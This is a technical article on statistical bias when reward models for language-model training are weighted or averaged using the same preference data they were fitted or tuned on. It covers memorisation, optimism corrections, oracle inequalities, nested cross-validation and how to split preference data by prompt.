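The expected optimism on a pair is therefore the covariance between the recorded choice and the model's fitted gap for that pair. If the choice played no part in the fit, the covariance is zero. At the other extreme, a model might give a probability of 0.99 to whichever response the judge picked. Its gap is then 4.60 if the judge picked a and −4.60 if the judge picked b. If judges pick a with probability 0.8, the covariance is 2 × 4.60 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.47. The model has a loss of 0.01 on the recorded judgements and would have a loss of 1.48 on fresh judgements of the same pairs.

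The formula also covers averages. Under reward averaging, the combined gap is the weighted sum of the candidates' gaps, and the covariance of a sum is the sum of the covariances. For weights fixed in advance, the expected optimism of the average on fresh judgements of the same pairs is therefore

O(w) = w₁O₁ + … + w_M O_M.

In-sample weighting in effect minimises the true loss minus the optimism, O(w). The optimiser can lower its score by finding a better average or by moving weight to the candidates with the most optimism. Reusing the data distorts the weights only if the candidates differ in optimism, because otherwise O(w) is the same for all weights.

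### A candidate that memorises

Suppose model M gives a probability of 0.99 to every recorded choice in its training data. On new pairs, it gives one response in each pair a probability of 0.9, but the judge picks that response 65% of the time. Model S always gives one response in each pair a probability of 0.7, and the judge picks that response 70% of the time on both training and new pairs.

| Prediction | Log loss on training pairs | Log loss on new pairs | Optimism |
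|---|---|---|---|
| Model M | 0.010 | 0.874 | 0.864 |
| Model S | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

In-sample weighting gives all the weight to model M. M assigns a higher probability than S to the recorded choice on every training pair, so moving weight from S to M lowers the loss on each pair, whether the developer averages rewards or probabilities. On new pairs, M's average loss is 0.874, which is worse than guessing. M is right only slightly less often than S, but it is wrong on 35% of new pairs, and its loss on each of those is 2.303.

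Weights chosen on held-out pairs would be very different, but they would not necessarily exclude M, because an overconfident model can still contribute useful information when its weight is small. If the two models' errors on new pairs are independent, the best weights for reward averaging are about 0.24 on M and 0.76 on S, with a loss of 0.577. For probability averaging, they are about 0.29 and 0.71, with a loss of 0.578.

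### When reuse is harmless

Scoring candidates on the data they were fitted to does little harm if each candidate has few parameters and the data are plentiful. For linear regression, *Selection of Regression Models under Linear Restrictions for Fixed and Random Designs* (2020) gives the total expected optimism as twice the noise variance times the number of free coefficients. This total does not depend on the number of observations, n, so the optimism per observation shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

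For log loss, the total optimism is approximately the number of coefficients, k, which is where the penalty in the Akaike information criterion comes from. With n training pairs, the optimism per pair is about k / n, so 10 coefficients and 10,000 pairs give about 0.001. Half of the optimism arises because the fitted model does better than the pseudo-true model on the training pairs, and the other half because it does worse on new ones.

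If no average of the candidates is correct, the unavoidable excess loss per pair stays above some positive number while k / n goes to zero. Optimism then becomes negligible compared with the excess loss, and in-sample weights can also be asymptotically optimal.

However, real datasets may be far too small to approach this limit. Pukdee and colleagues trained linear reward models on frozen features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight language model, using 10,000 pairs from each of several datasets. The language model represents a response with 4,096 numbers, so k / n is about 0.41. The approximation is unreliable when the ratio is this large, but optimism on this scale would exceed most real differences between reward models. Reducing k / n below an excess loss of 0.02 would require more than 200,000 pairs. A penalty on large coefficients would reduce the optimism.

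Suppose the candidates are nested linear reward models, each with all the features of the previous one and a few more, and the developer fits them by minimising log loss without a penalty. Any average of their rewards is also a linear reward model with the features of the largest candidate. The largest candidate already has the lowest training loss of all such models, so in-sample weighting always selects it, no matter how many of its features are noise.

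### Correcting the training loss for optimism

Instead of avoiding reuse, a developer could estimate the optimism and add it back. Vassend (2026), in *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions*, develops this idea for probability averaging. Every candidate trains on all the data. Let pₘᵢ be the probability that candidate m then gives to the recorded choice on pair i. The weights minimise

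Σₘ wₘ log wₘ + n Σₘ wₘ Oₘ − Σᵢ log(Σₘ wₘ pₘᵢ).

The first term is lowest when the weights are equal, so it discourages extreme weights. With five candidates it ranges only from −1.61 to 0, and it does not grow with the amount of data, so it matters mainly in small samples. The middle term penalizes each candidate for its optimism, and the last term is the total training loss of the weighted average. The criterion is convex and has a single solution.

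Equivalently, the method starts from prior weights proportional to e^(−nOₘ), which are small for candidates with high optimism, and adds to the training loss the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the chosen weights from these prior weights. Vassend justifies using this divergence with a uniqueness theorem. If the method must give all the weight to one candidate, it should choose the one with the lowest sum of training loss and optimism, which is the standard rule for selecting a model. Within a broad family of divergences, only the Kullback-Leibler divergence, with a coefficient of exactly one, always agrees with that rule.

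An older method uses the same sum but weights each candidate in proportion to e^(−total score), as AIC weights do. As data accumulate, these weights concentrate on a single candidate even when an average would predict better. If one candidate's corrected loss is 0.001 per pair lower than another's, the total difference over 10,000 pairs is 10, and the better candidate gets about 22,000 times the weight. Vassend's criterion avoids this because it scores the average itself rather than each candidate separately.

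### Convergence despite reuse

Vassend proves that, for any fixed weights, the criterion divided by n converges to the true expected loss of the average. The theorem explicitly allows the same data to train and weight the candidates. Besides independent observations and finite expected losses, it assumes that each candidate approaches some fixed predictive distribution in two ways:

- On new data, the average absolute difference between the candidate's log loss and that of the fixed distribution tends to zero.
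- On the training data, the same average difference also tends to zero.

The theorem depends mainly on its condition on the training data. If a candidate behaves like one fixed distribution on both sets, its losses on them must converge, since a fixed distribution has no optimism. The proof shows that optimism per observation tends to zero under these assumptions. The theorem therefore shows that the correction does no harm in large samples, where reuse is harmless anyway, but not that it can fix candidates whose optimism persists.

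The conclusion is also weaker than asymptotic optimality. The theorem gives no convergence rate, so it doesn't establish that the remaining error is small relative to the excess loss when the excess loss is also small.

Two further results apply to finite samples. If overfitting is insignificant, a bound on the expected loss has the same form as the criterion, with any prior weights. If every candidate overfits heavily, the divergence from the optimism-penalising prior weights dominates a different bound, which suggests staying close to those weights. The strength of this second bound depends on m, the smallest ratio of new-data loss to training loss among the candidates, and m must be greater than 1. In the example above, the ratio is 87 for model M but exactly 1 for model S, so m is 1 and the bound does not apply. The bound therefore does not cover a mixture of memorising and well-behaved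 candidates, where in-sample weighting does the most damage.

### How the corrected method performs

Vassend first tested the method on simulated linear regressions. The outcome depended on up to 20 predictors, and each of the ten candidates used between one and five of them, chosen at random. Sample sizes ranged from 10 to 200, with 1,000 repetitions at each. The method clearly beat stacking with log loss in very small samples and matched it in larger ones. Its weights also varied less between simulated datasets at every sample size.

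In one variation, Vassend replaced the optimism-penalising prior weights with equal ones, leaving only the training loss and the mild pull towards equal weights. This is close to a direct test of in-sample weighting, and the predictions became much worse. The candidates had at most six coefficients, including the intercept, so optimism can distort the weights even for small regressions when data are scarce.

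The second test used twelve public datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. The candidates were logistic regression, elastic net regression, gradient boosting, a support vector machine, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour method. The table shows the log loss on held-out data for seven of the datasets and the mean over all twelve. "Stacking" means cross-validated probability averaging, and "exponential weights" means the older weights described above.

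| Dataset | Observations | Vassend's method | Stacking | Exponential weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cervical cancer | 65 | 0.270 | 0.287 | 0.272 |
| Fertility | 99 | 0.275 | 0.286 | 0.283 |
| Heart failure | 299 | 0.512 | 0.512 | 0.513 |
| Breast cancer | 682 | 0.097 | 0.104 | 0.102 |
| German credit | 999 | 0.481 | 0.483 | 0.495 |
| Wine quality | 1,599 | 0.418 | 0.415 | 0.418 |
| Income | 30,161 | 0.326 | 0.321 | 0.345 |
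| Mean of all twelve | | 0.337 | 0.341 | 0.344 |

Vassend's method had the best score on nine of the twelve datasets, including heart failure, where it tied to three decimal places. The comparison also included three more flexible ways of combining the candidates, and at least one of these scored best on each of the other three datasets. Vassend suggests that non-linear combinations suit some data better.

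That cannot be the whole explanation, because ordinary stacking is just as linear as Vassend's method and beat it on the two largest datasets. Plausibly, this is because flexible candidates such as random forests can fit their training data almost perfectly at any sample size, so their training scores still overstate their performance on large datasets and the theorem's assumption fails. Preference datasets often contain tens of thousands of pairs, so they are closer in size to the income data than to the cervical cancer data.

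### Do reward models memorise their training pairs?

The evidence suggests that large reward models readily do so if they are trained for long enough. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured something close to optimism for individual pairs. They trained 25 versions of a reward model on different subsets of the same data, so that 20 versions were trained on each pair and 5 were not. They then compared the average probability each group gave to the recorded choice.

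The reward model was a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, and training adjusted an added set of 22.5 million parameters. The two datasets were PRISM, with 57,900 pairs, and Community Alignment, with 137,000. For most pairs, the versions trained on the pair gave it a higher probability than the versions that were not. Validation accuracy was highest after one epoch (one pass through the data), at 65% on PRISM and 72% on Community Alignment. After three epochs it had fallen to 63% and 69%, although the training loss had dropped sharply with each new pass. In-sample weighting would therefore favour the three-epoch version over the one-epoch version, despite its lower validation accuracy. When the researchers continued five of the runs to ten epochs, the pattern of training loss indicated that the model had memorised all the data.

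*Command A* (2025), a report on a language model from Cohere, describes a "catastrophic collapse" in reward model performance during a second epoch on the same data. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that training and validation performance on HH-RLHF moved almost together in the first epoch. After that, training performance kept improving while test performance stalled or declined.

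The damage is sometimes harder to see. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found no significant drop in evaluation accuracy even after five epochs, and *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports only minor variation in validation loss for small reward models trained for five epochs. But accuracy can stay the same despite optimism because it doesn't measure confidence. If a model becomes more certain of the same rankings, its accuracy doesn't change, but its log loss on new pairs may rise.

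Theory explains why reward models easily memorise preference data. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, study models that can give each response any reward. If the set of responses is fixed and the pairs always come from the same distribution, the fitted rewards converge to the true ones. But they give an example with three responses, in which judges compare the first and second 1,000 times but the first and third only once. The log loss is lowest when the winner of that single comparison has an infinitely higher reward than the loser. If the first response's true reward is 1 higher than the third's, the third wins with probability 0.27. Zhu and colleagues prove that for any sample size above 500, there is a problem of this kind in which the excess loss exceeds any chosen number with probability at least 0.09.

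Real preference data are closer to having one judgement per pair than 1,000. In PRISM, for example, only the person who wrote the prompt judges the responses to it, so collecting more data adds new pairs rather than repeated judgements of existing ones. A network flexible enough to fit every pair separately cannot distinguish a pair on which 80% of judges would agree from one on which all would.

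Stopping training early reduces the problem. Zhu and colleagues show that if all rewards start equal, then after one step of training each response's reward is proportional to its wins minus its losses, so a response that appears in only one comparison cannot have a reward far above the others. In their experiments with reward models of 125 million to 3 billion parameters, ordinary training began to overfit after one or two epochs.

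### Why memorisation breaks the theorem

A candidate that memorises its training data cannot meet the training-data condition in Vassend's theorem if people's choices are partly random. If judges pick the better response with probability 0.8, every fixed distribution has an expected log loss of at least 0.500, so its average loss on a large training set must be close to 0.500 or higher. A candidate that has memorised the set has an average loss of about 0.010. The average difference between the candidate's loss and the fixed distribution's is therefore at least about 0.49, however many pairs there are.

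Where people have judged the same pairs repeatedly, those judgements can be used to estimate the loss that randomness in people's choices makes unavoidable. If a reward model's training loss is clearly below this estimate, in-sample weighting is unsafe for that model. Passing this check does not make it safe to reuse the training data, because a model can memorise some pairs and still have a high average loss on the others.

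A network of fixed size cannot memorise an unlimited number of pairs, so the condition might eventually hold. But with 22.5 million adjustable parameters, k / n would fall below 0.02 only after more than a billion pairs. The parameter count probably overstates the effective flexibility of a network that starts from a pretrained language model and trains for one epoch, so fewer pairs may be enough, though nobody has shown how many.

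### What the correction costs and what it cannot repair

Vassend's criterion requires an estimate of each candidate's optimism, which the experiments computed by five-fold cross-validation as the held-out loss minus the training loss. Adding this estimate to a candidate's training loss gives exactly its cross-validated loss. This version of the method therefore saves no computation over ordinary five-fold stacking with retraining, since both train each candidate six times.

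Vassend points out that other estimates of optimism would also work, and finds that the AIC penalty often does better than cross-validation in small samples when the candidates are parametric models fitted by maximum likelihood. The penalty is far too large to be useful for a large network. With 22.5 million parameters and 57,900 pairs, it would be 389 per pair, whereas the memorising model M had an optimism of 0.864.

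Even a perfect estimate of optimism doesn't guarantee the best weights, because it is a single number for each candidate. If the criterion is given the exact optimism of models M and S, it puts a weight of about 0.08 on M when there are many pairs. This is far better than the 1.00 that in-sample weighting gives, and if the models' errors are independent, the loss on new pairs is 0.595. But the best weight would then be 0.29, with a loss of 0.578, so the correction achieves only about half of the possible improvement over model S alone.

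Suppose instead that M is wrong on every new pair that S gets wrong. M then adds nothing and should get no weight. The criterion would still give M a weight of 0.08, for a loss of 0.616 against 0.611 for S alone, because M's training predictions are 0.99 on every pair in both situations. The benefit of averaging depends on whether the two models make the same errors, and the training data no longer shows this once M has memorised it.

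Real reward models probably have a milder form of this problem, because their optimism varies from pair to pair. Verhoeven and colleagues found that their reward models generally predicted that people would prefer longer responses. The models had learned the exceptions in their training data, where the judge picked the shorter response, but on unseen pairs they still predicted the longer response would win. Two reward models could therefore both get these exceptions right in-sample and then make the same mistakes on new pairs, and one average per candidate cannot show this overlap.

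Out-of-fold predictions show, pair by pair, how the candidates' errors overlap. Summarising them in one number per candidate may still help in small samples, where there is too little data to learn that overlap. With tens of thousands of pairs, a developer who has already computed the out-of-fold predictions has good reason to fit the weights to them directly.

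## Does refitting help if the settings were tuned on the same data?

Many developers do something between in-sample weighting and full cross-validation. They retrain every reward model for each fold, so no version trains on the pairs it scores. But they had already chosen the learning rate, features, checkpoint or architecture using results on all the pairs. The recorded choices in a left-out fold can therefore still influence the predictions for that fold through these settings.

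Refitting helps, and often makes the remaining bias negligible. The amount left depends mainly on how many settings the tuning could have ended with. Trying 1,000 combinations of settings adds little bias with a few thousand pairs. But picking 100 features out of 5,000 by their correlation with the labels can make the score worthless on a small dataset, even if the developer refits every parameter in every fold.

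### Where the averaging theorems stop

The theorem of Hansen and Racine does not cover estimators tuned on the same outcomes. It applies only to linear estimators, whose fitted values are Py, where y is the list of outcomes and P is a matrix that does not depend on y. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, qualifies if the analyst fixes the penalty in advance. If the analyst instead picks the penalty with the lowest cross-validation error, P depends on y and the theorem no longer applies. It also doesn't apply to a regression on features chosen because they correlate best with the outcomes.

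The restriction matters in the first step of the proof. In leave-one-out cross-validation, the matrix P has zeros on its diagonal, so an outcome never enters its own prediction directly. But if P depends on y, that outcome can still change the other entries in its row, so the held-out loss is no longer unbiased.

Wan and colleagues, whose theorem is the closest match to cross-validated reward averaging, prove their results for candidates with given sets of features. In their implementation, they use the data to choose those sets, a step their theorems do not cover. They fit a penalised regression to all the observations, with a penalty chosen by cross-validation, and rank the features by the size of their coefficients. They then rank the remaining features by their individual association with the outcome and divide the ranked list into candidates. They refit the coefficients in each fold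 but reuse the ranking and the penalties.

The procedure can still predict well. In one of their logistic simulations, with 1,000 features and 200 observations, its log loss on new data was between 0.123 and 0.172, depending on the penalty, compared with 0.188 for the lasso. But the ranking weakens one of their arguments. On a dataset of 71 observations and 4,088 genes, averaging had a lower cross-validation score than selecting one candidate, and they infer that it predicts better out of sample. That score was computed after a ranking that used all 71 outcomes. Averaging also can't score worse than selection on this measure, because it can put all the weight on one candidate. Their test on 100 random splits into 50 training and 21 test observations is better evidence, and averaging had the lowest errors there too.

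### Choosing from a finite library

The main positive result concerns a simpler task than weighting, which is to pick one candidate from a finite list, or library. Van der Vaart, Dudoit and van der Laan (2006), in *Oracle inequalities for multi-fold cross validation*, compare the candidate that cross-validation picks with the oracle choice, the one that someone who knew the true expected loss would pick. Van der Laan, Polley and Hubbard (2007), in the paper that introduced the name "super learner", state a version for squared error. For a library of L candidates and n observations, of which a share p is held out each time, it has the form

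E[excess loss of the chosen candidate] ≤ (1 + 2δ) × E[excess loss of the oracle choice] + C(δ) × (1 + log L) / (np).

The number δ can be any positive number, and C(δ) is a constant that grows as δ shrinks. The conditions are:

- The split into training and test parts does not depend on the data.
- Every candidate trains only on the training part.
- The test part is a substantial share of the data, which rules out leave-one-out cross-validation.
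- The loss is bounded.
- The variance of a candidate's excess loss on one observation is at most a constant times its mean.

For log loss, the last two conditions hold if the fitted reward gaps and the true log odds stay within fixed limits.

The inequality does not require a candidate to converge to a stable limit, or every candidate to be wrong. It can therefore cover neural reward models, for which the averaging theorems lack a common limit. It avoids that problem by comparing versions trained on part of the data with one another, so it does not directly cover models retrained on all the pairs. Valdes, Interian and colleagues (2021) note in *Conditional Super Learner* that if the loss is convex, a developer can average the chosen candidate's versions from the different folds instead of retraining, and the same kind of inequality holds. With five folds, this means running five networks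 for each candidate.

The logarithm comes from bounding the chance that any candidate's held-out loss is far from its true loss. Each held-out loss is a mean over n independent pairs, so the chance that it differs from the true loss by more than a given margin falls exponentially with n. With L candidates, the chance that at least one differs by that much is at most L times as large. Widening the margin slightly offsets the factor of L, so the margin needed is of order √(log L / n).

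The variance condition improves this to log L / n. A candidate that is nearly as good as the best one makes similar predictions, so chance has little effect on the difference between their scores. A much worse candidate has a noisier score, but chance would have to overcome a much larger gap for it to win. With L = 1,000 candidates and n = 5,000 pairs, √(log L / n) is 0.037, while log L / n is 0.0014.

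The proven constants are too large for these inequalities to give useful numerical bounds. In *The state learner*, Munch and Gerds (2024) derive a version for survival analysis with every constant explicit. With five folds, a time horizon of 1 and δ = ½, the added term is 4,440 × log(1 + L) / n. For L = 1,000 candidates and n = 10,000 observations, this is about 3.1, but the error being bounded can never exceed 2. The result is more useful for seeing how the added error changes with L and n than for estimating its size in a particular dataset.

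### From choosing to weighting

Van der Laan, Polley and Hubbard extend the result to weights by treating each set of weights on a fine grid as another member of the library. Five candidates with weights in steps of 0.01 give about 4.6 million combinations, but its logarithm is only 15.3. As long as the number of combinations grows no faster than a fixed power of n, the error added by selecting among them is of order log n / n.

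The ratio of the excess losses therefore tends to one if the oracle's excess loss, summed over the n observations, grows faster than log n. The theorem of Yu and colleagues requires this sum to grow faster than √n. With 10,000 pairs, log n is 9.2 and √n is 100, so the library approach can cover cases in which the best average is only slightly wrong. This comparison ignores constants. Van der Laan and colleagues also prove their version for squared error and for fold versions of the candidates.

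If the oracle's excess loss shrinks too fast for the ratio to approach one, the excess loss of the cross-validated average is still provably of order log n / n. The guarantee therefore remains useful when a candidate is correct.

### A tuned candidate is a library

Suppose a developer tries 20 learning rates for one reward model and keeps the one with the best cross-validation score. With different data, the developer might have kept any of the others. If the held-out loss is close to the true loss for all 20 at once, it is also close for whichever one the developer keeps. The analysis therefore has to count every configuration the tuning could have selected, even though only one becomes a candidate.

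When several candidates are tuned separately, their numbers of configurations multiply, so the logarithms add. The table shows the resulting penalty for 10,000 pairs, ignoring constants.

| What the developer chose using the recorded preferences | Possible outcomes | Logarithm | Logarithm / 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 20 checkpoints | 20 | 3.0 | 0.0003 |
| One of 1,000 combinations of settings | 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.0007 |
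| One of 1,000 combinations for each of five candidates | 10¹⁵ | 34.5 | 0.0035 |
| 100 of 4,096 features | about 10²⁰³ | 467 | 0.047 |

Compared with the unavoidable excess loss of 0.02, the first two increases in loss are negligible, the third is modest, and the last is more than twice that excess loss.

Tuning candidates separately has another drawback. The configuration with the lowest loss on its own may not be the most useful in an average, because a slightly worse one may make errors that differ more from those of the other candidates. Phillips and colleagues recommend entering variants of the same method with different settings as separate candidates, so that fitting the weights determines how much each one counts. This also makes the size of the library explicit.

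Checkpoints need particular care because a developer may stop training in each fold when the loss on the left-out pairs is lowest, and then use those same pairs for weighting. With 20 checkpoints and five folds of 1,000 pairs, this can inflate accuracy by up to 3.9 percentage points, because each fold's choice is based on only 1,000 pairs. Choosing one checkpoint for all five folds can inflate it by at most 1.7 points. Both effects are usually much smaller because neighbouring checkpoints make similar predictions, but a shared number of training steps is still safer.

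### How far tuning inflates a score

The oracle inequality bounds the true loss of the chosen configuration, but on average the winning score still makes that configuration look better than it is. If 1,000 configurations are equally good, choosing any of them does no harm, but the best score differs from the others only by luck.

With 5,000 pairs, the standard error of an accuracy is at most 0.5 / √5,000, or 0.71 percentage points. The largest error among L configurations has an expected value of at most √(2 log L) standard errors, which is 3.7 standard errors for L = 1,000. The best configuration's measured accuracy can therefore exceed its true accuracy by up to about 2.6 percentage points on average. With 50,000 pairs and the same L, the limit is 0.8 points. The number of configurations matters much less than the number of pairs. With 5,000 pairs, the limit is 1.5 points for 10 configurations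 and 3.7 points for a million.

Configurations of the same reward model usually agree on most pairs, which reduces the inflation. If any two of the 1,000 configurations differ in correctness on 10% of pairs, the limit with 5,000 pairs falls from 2.6 to about 1.2 points. That still matters when comparing reward models. In Verhoeven and colleagues' experiments, for example, two extra epochs of training lowered validation accuracy on PRISM by only two points.

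### How tuning shifts the weights

An inflated score affects the weights if the developer tuned some candidates more than others. Suppose reward models A and B have the same expected log loss and the best weights are ½ and ½. The developer used 5,000 pairs to choose A from 1,000 equally good configurations, and did not tune B. On a single pair, the loss of A's configurations varies around their shared average with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the difference between A's loss and B's has a standard deviation of 0.2.

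The chosen version of A then has a held-out loss that is up to about 0.005 too low. This error moves the weight on A that minimizes the held-out loss from 0.50 to about 0.63. The true loss rises by only 0.0003 as a result, because the loss of a reward average is roughly a parabola in the weight on A and is nearly flat close to its minimum. By comparison, averaging lowers the loss by 0.005 relative to using either model alone.

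In this approximation, the added loss is at most r² × log L / n, where r is the ratio of the two standard deviations, here ½. This bound has the same form as the extra term in the oracle inequality, but its constant is much smaller than the proven ones. After uneven tuning, the weights are therefore an unreliable measure of which reward model is better, even when the average is nearly optimal.

### Choosing features before cross-validation

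The reassuring arithmetic depends on log L being small compared with n. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman show what happens otherwise in *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (2009). They generate 50 samples in two equal classes, with 5,000 features unrelated to the class, so every classifier has a true error rate of 50%. They select the 100 features most correlated with the labels across all 50 samples, then cross-validate a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training sample. The average cross-validated error is about 3%.

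The classifier never trains on the sample it predicts, but that sample's label helped choose the features. The 100 selected features have, by chance, an average absolute correlation of about 0.38 with the labels. Because the selection used all 50 labels, much of that correlation is also present in the left-out samples. Together, the features almost identify the class of a left-out sample, but the correlations disappear on new samples.

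There are about e⁴⁸⁷ ways to choose 100 features from 5,000, so log L is about 487. With n = 50, log L / n is about 9.7. An error rate can never exceed 1, so the bound doesn't limit it.

The same mistake has occurred in published research. *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation* describes a 2002 reanalysis by Ambroise and McLachlan of gene-expression studies with fewer than 100 samples and thousands of features. Selecting features outside the cross-validation loop gave error rates close to zero, but the error on samples kept out of the selection was 15 to 20 percentage points higher. In one case, the cross-validated error was still zero after the researchers scrambled the labels.

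Larger datasets reduce the problem but do not remove it. Suppose a developer has 10,000 preference pairs and a language model that represents each response with 4,096 numbers, none of which is related to the preferences. If these features are independent, the 100 that correlate most strongly with the recorded choices have an average correlation of only about 0.026. Adding them together with the right signs would still give a cross-validated accuracy of about 60%, although the true accuracy is 50%.

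The remedy is to repeat the selection inside each fold, using only that fold's training pairs. Phillips and colleagues treat the selection rule and the model fitted after it as a single candidate, and different folds may keep different features. Before cross-validation, they allow the feature set to be reduced only in ways that ignore the outcomes, such as dropping nearly constant features.

*On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (2019) shows that preprocessing the data before splitting it can bias the score in either direction, even if the preprocessing ignores the outcomes. The paper therefore disputes the textbook's advice that analysts can safely select the highest-variance features before the split. For reward models, the more serious risk is a starting checkpoint already trained on the same preference pairs, because that training used the outcomes.

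### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation makes tuning part of the training procedure. To obtain weights that tuning has not distorted, a developer can proceed as follows:

1. Split the preference pairs into outer folds and set one aside.
2. Split the remaining pairs into inner folds. For each candidate, train every configuration on all but one inner fold, score it on the one left out, and repeat for each inner fold.
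3. Keep the configuration with the best inner score and retrain it on all the pairs outside the outer fold.
4. Record the reward gaps that the retrained model gives to the pairs in the outer fold.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every outer fold, and fit the weights to the recorded gaps.
6. Tune each candidate once more on all the pairs, retrain it, and apply the weights.

The chosen configuration may differ between outer folds. This is acceptable because the weights now apply to a procedure that includes tuning. However, the procedure may behave less consistently if small changes in the data lead to very different configurations. With five outer folds, five inner folds and 20 configurations, a candidate needs 606 training runs, compared with 101 when tuning and weighting share one set of five folds.

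Steps 1 to 6 produce weights but no unbiased score for the finished average, because the weights were fitted to the recorded gaps. An unbiased score requires another cross-validation loop around the whole procedure, including the weighting. Mnich, Kitlas Golińska and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Bias Corrected Cross Validation applied to Super Learning*, count 110 training runs per candidate with ten outer and ten inner folds, even without tuning settings.

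They also measured the effect of the extra loop. Their artificial datasets had 5,000 features and up to 200 observations, and six learning methods each selected 100 features inside the folds. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. "Reused predictions" means that the same out-of-fold predictions were used both to fit the combination and to score it. The models in the last column were trained on 90% of the sample, as in ten-fold cross-validation.

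| Observations | Combination | Reused predictions | Nested cross-validation | New data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Best single method | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 50 | Non-negative weights | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| 50 | Equal weights | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| 200 | Best single method | 0.822 | 0.794 | 0.816 |
| 200 | Non-negative weights | 0.829 | 0.814 | 0.827 |
| 200 | Equal weights | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.816 |

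With 50 observations, reusing the predictions overstated the AUC of the first two combinations by about 0.04. With 200, the score from reused predictions was closer to the result on new data than the nested score was. Mnich and colleagues call their results ambiguous, because nested cross-validation's pessimistic bias could exceed the optimism it removed. Most preference datasets are far larger than these, so both biases should be smaller there.

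Mnich and colleagues also test a correction that takes less computation because it needs no retraining. It draws rows at random, with replacement, from the table of out-of-fold predictions, fits the combination to those rows, and scores it on the rows that were not drawn. Averaging over many draws gave scores close to those of nested cross-validation for samples of 100 or more. The method was originally designed to correct for the choice of settings. A developer who uses it for that purpose must keep the out-of-fold predictions of every configuration, including the rejected ones, and repeat the choice in each draw. The method cannot correct for selecting features with all the labels, because that selection affects every prediction in the table.

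### Returning to the same held-out set

Configurations are easy to count if the developer lists them in advance. But developers often look at a score, change something, and look again, so each new configuration depends on earlier results. The library then includes every configuration the developer would have tried if the scores had been different. If the developer learns only whether the latest change helped in each of 1,000 rounds, there are up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible histories. The natural logarithm of that number is 693, compared with 6.9 for 1,000 configurations fixed in advance. So with 5,000 pairs, the limit on how much tuning can inflate accuracy rises from 2.6 to 26 percentage points.

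*The Ladder* (Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on competition leaderboards that exploits this. A contestant submits random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and submits their majority vote. With 1,000 random submissions and 5,000 held-out pairs, the vote would score about 60% and the best single submission about 52%, although both have a true accuracy of 50%.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, show that an ordinary analysis can have a similar effect. They generated 10,000 training and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 irrelevant features. They then kept the features whose correlation with the label was large enough in both sets and had the same sign. A classifier using 500 of these features had a held-out accuracy of about 63%.

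Both papers propose limiting what the held-out set reveals. Dwork and colleagues' method reports the training score unless it differs from the held-out score by more than a noisy threshold, in which case it reports the held-out score with added noise. Blum and Hardt's leaderboard updates only when a submission beats the previous best by a clear margin. Fewer updates mean fewer possible histories. If only 10 of 1,000 rounds bring an improvement, and the developer learns nothing else, the logarithm of the number of possible histories falls from 693 to about 54.

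Studies of public benchmarks have found much less damage than these examples suggest. Benjamin Recht and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two image datasets that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy on the new ImageNet images was 11 to 14 percentage points lower, but the models ranked in nearly the same order, and improvements on the old test set carried over to the new one. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to slightly harder images, because overfitting from reuse should have shrunk the newest models' gains. Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared reused and final test scores in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

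One likely reason is that competing models make many of the same errors, so one is less likely to outscore another by chance. Researchers also usually change a model because they expect the change to work, not to extract information about individual test labels. These reasons apply to much ordinary tuning of reward models, but less to selecting features or training pairs by their effect on the held-out score. The image test sets were also large, with 10,000 and 50,000 examples, so a developer who reuses 2,000 held-out pairs has less protection against overfitting to them.

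A developer can measure how much tuning inflated the accuracy estimate by setting aside some pairs at the start and scoring the final average on them once. With 2,000 such pairs and an accuracy near 70%, the standard error is about one percentage point. That is small enough to detect inflation as large as that in Dwork and colleagues' experiment, but not the effect of trying a few dozen similar configurations.

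## How should preference data be split, and what if retraining is too expensive?

The pairs in a left-out fold can influence the models that predict them through the split itself, as well as through tuning. Many preference datasets contain groups of pairs that share a prompt, a response or an annotator, and a random split spreads each group over several folds.

### How a random split leaks

Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, asked annotators to rank four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of k responses yields k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt produced 6 to 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data, because each response could be used in up to k − 1 separate updates. They then kept all the pairs from a prompt in the same batch,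 which stopped the overfitting and greatly improved validation accuracy and log loss.

Shuffling would also distort a cross-validation score. Suppose the training folds contain A over B and B over C, and the left-out fold contains the pair A and C. If the ranking has no ties, A must beat C. A reward model gives each response one number, so a model that has memorised the first two choices must also score A above C. With five random folds, the training pairs determine the winner in about 36% of the left-out pairs in this way when annotators rank four responses, and in more than two-thirds when they rank nine. Candidates that memorise therefore get undeserved credit, as they do with in-sample weighting.

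Preference data should be split by prompt, so that all comparisons for a prompt fall in the same fold. Near-identical prompts should also share a fold. Ouyang and colleagues removed many of these by checking for long shared prefixes. They also split their data by customer, so that no customer with prompts in the training set had prompts in the validation or test set.

Whether to hold out annotators as well depends on whose preferences the average has to predict. Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the held-out group's preferences with 69.6% accuracy and the training groups' preferences with 72.4% accuracy. The held-out accuracy is the relevant figure if the policy will serve people who did not label the training data.

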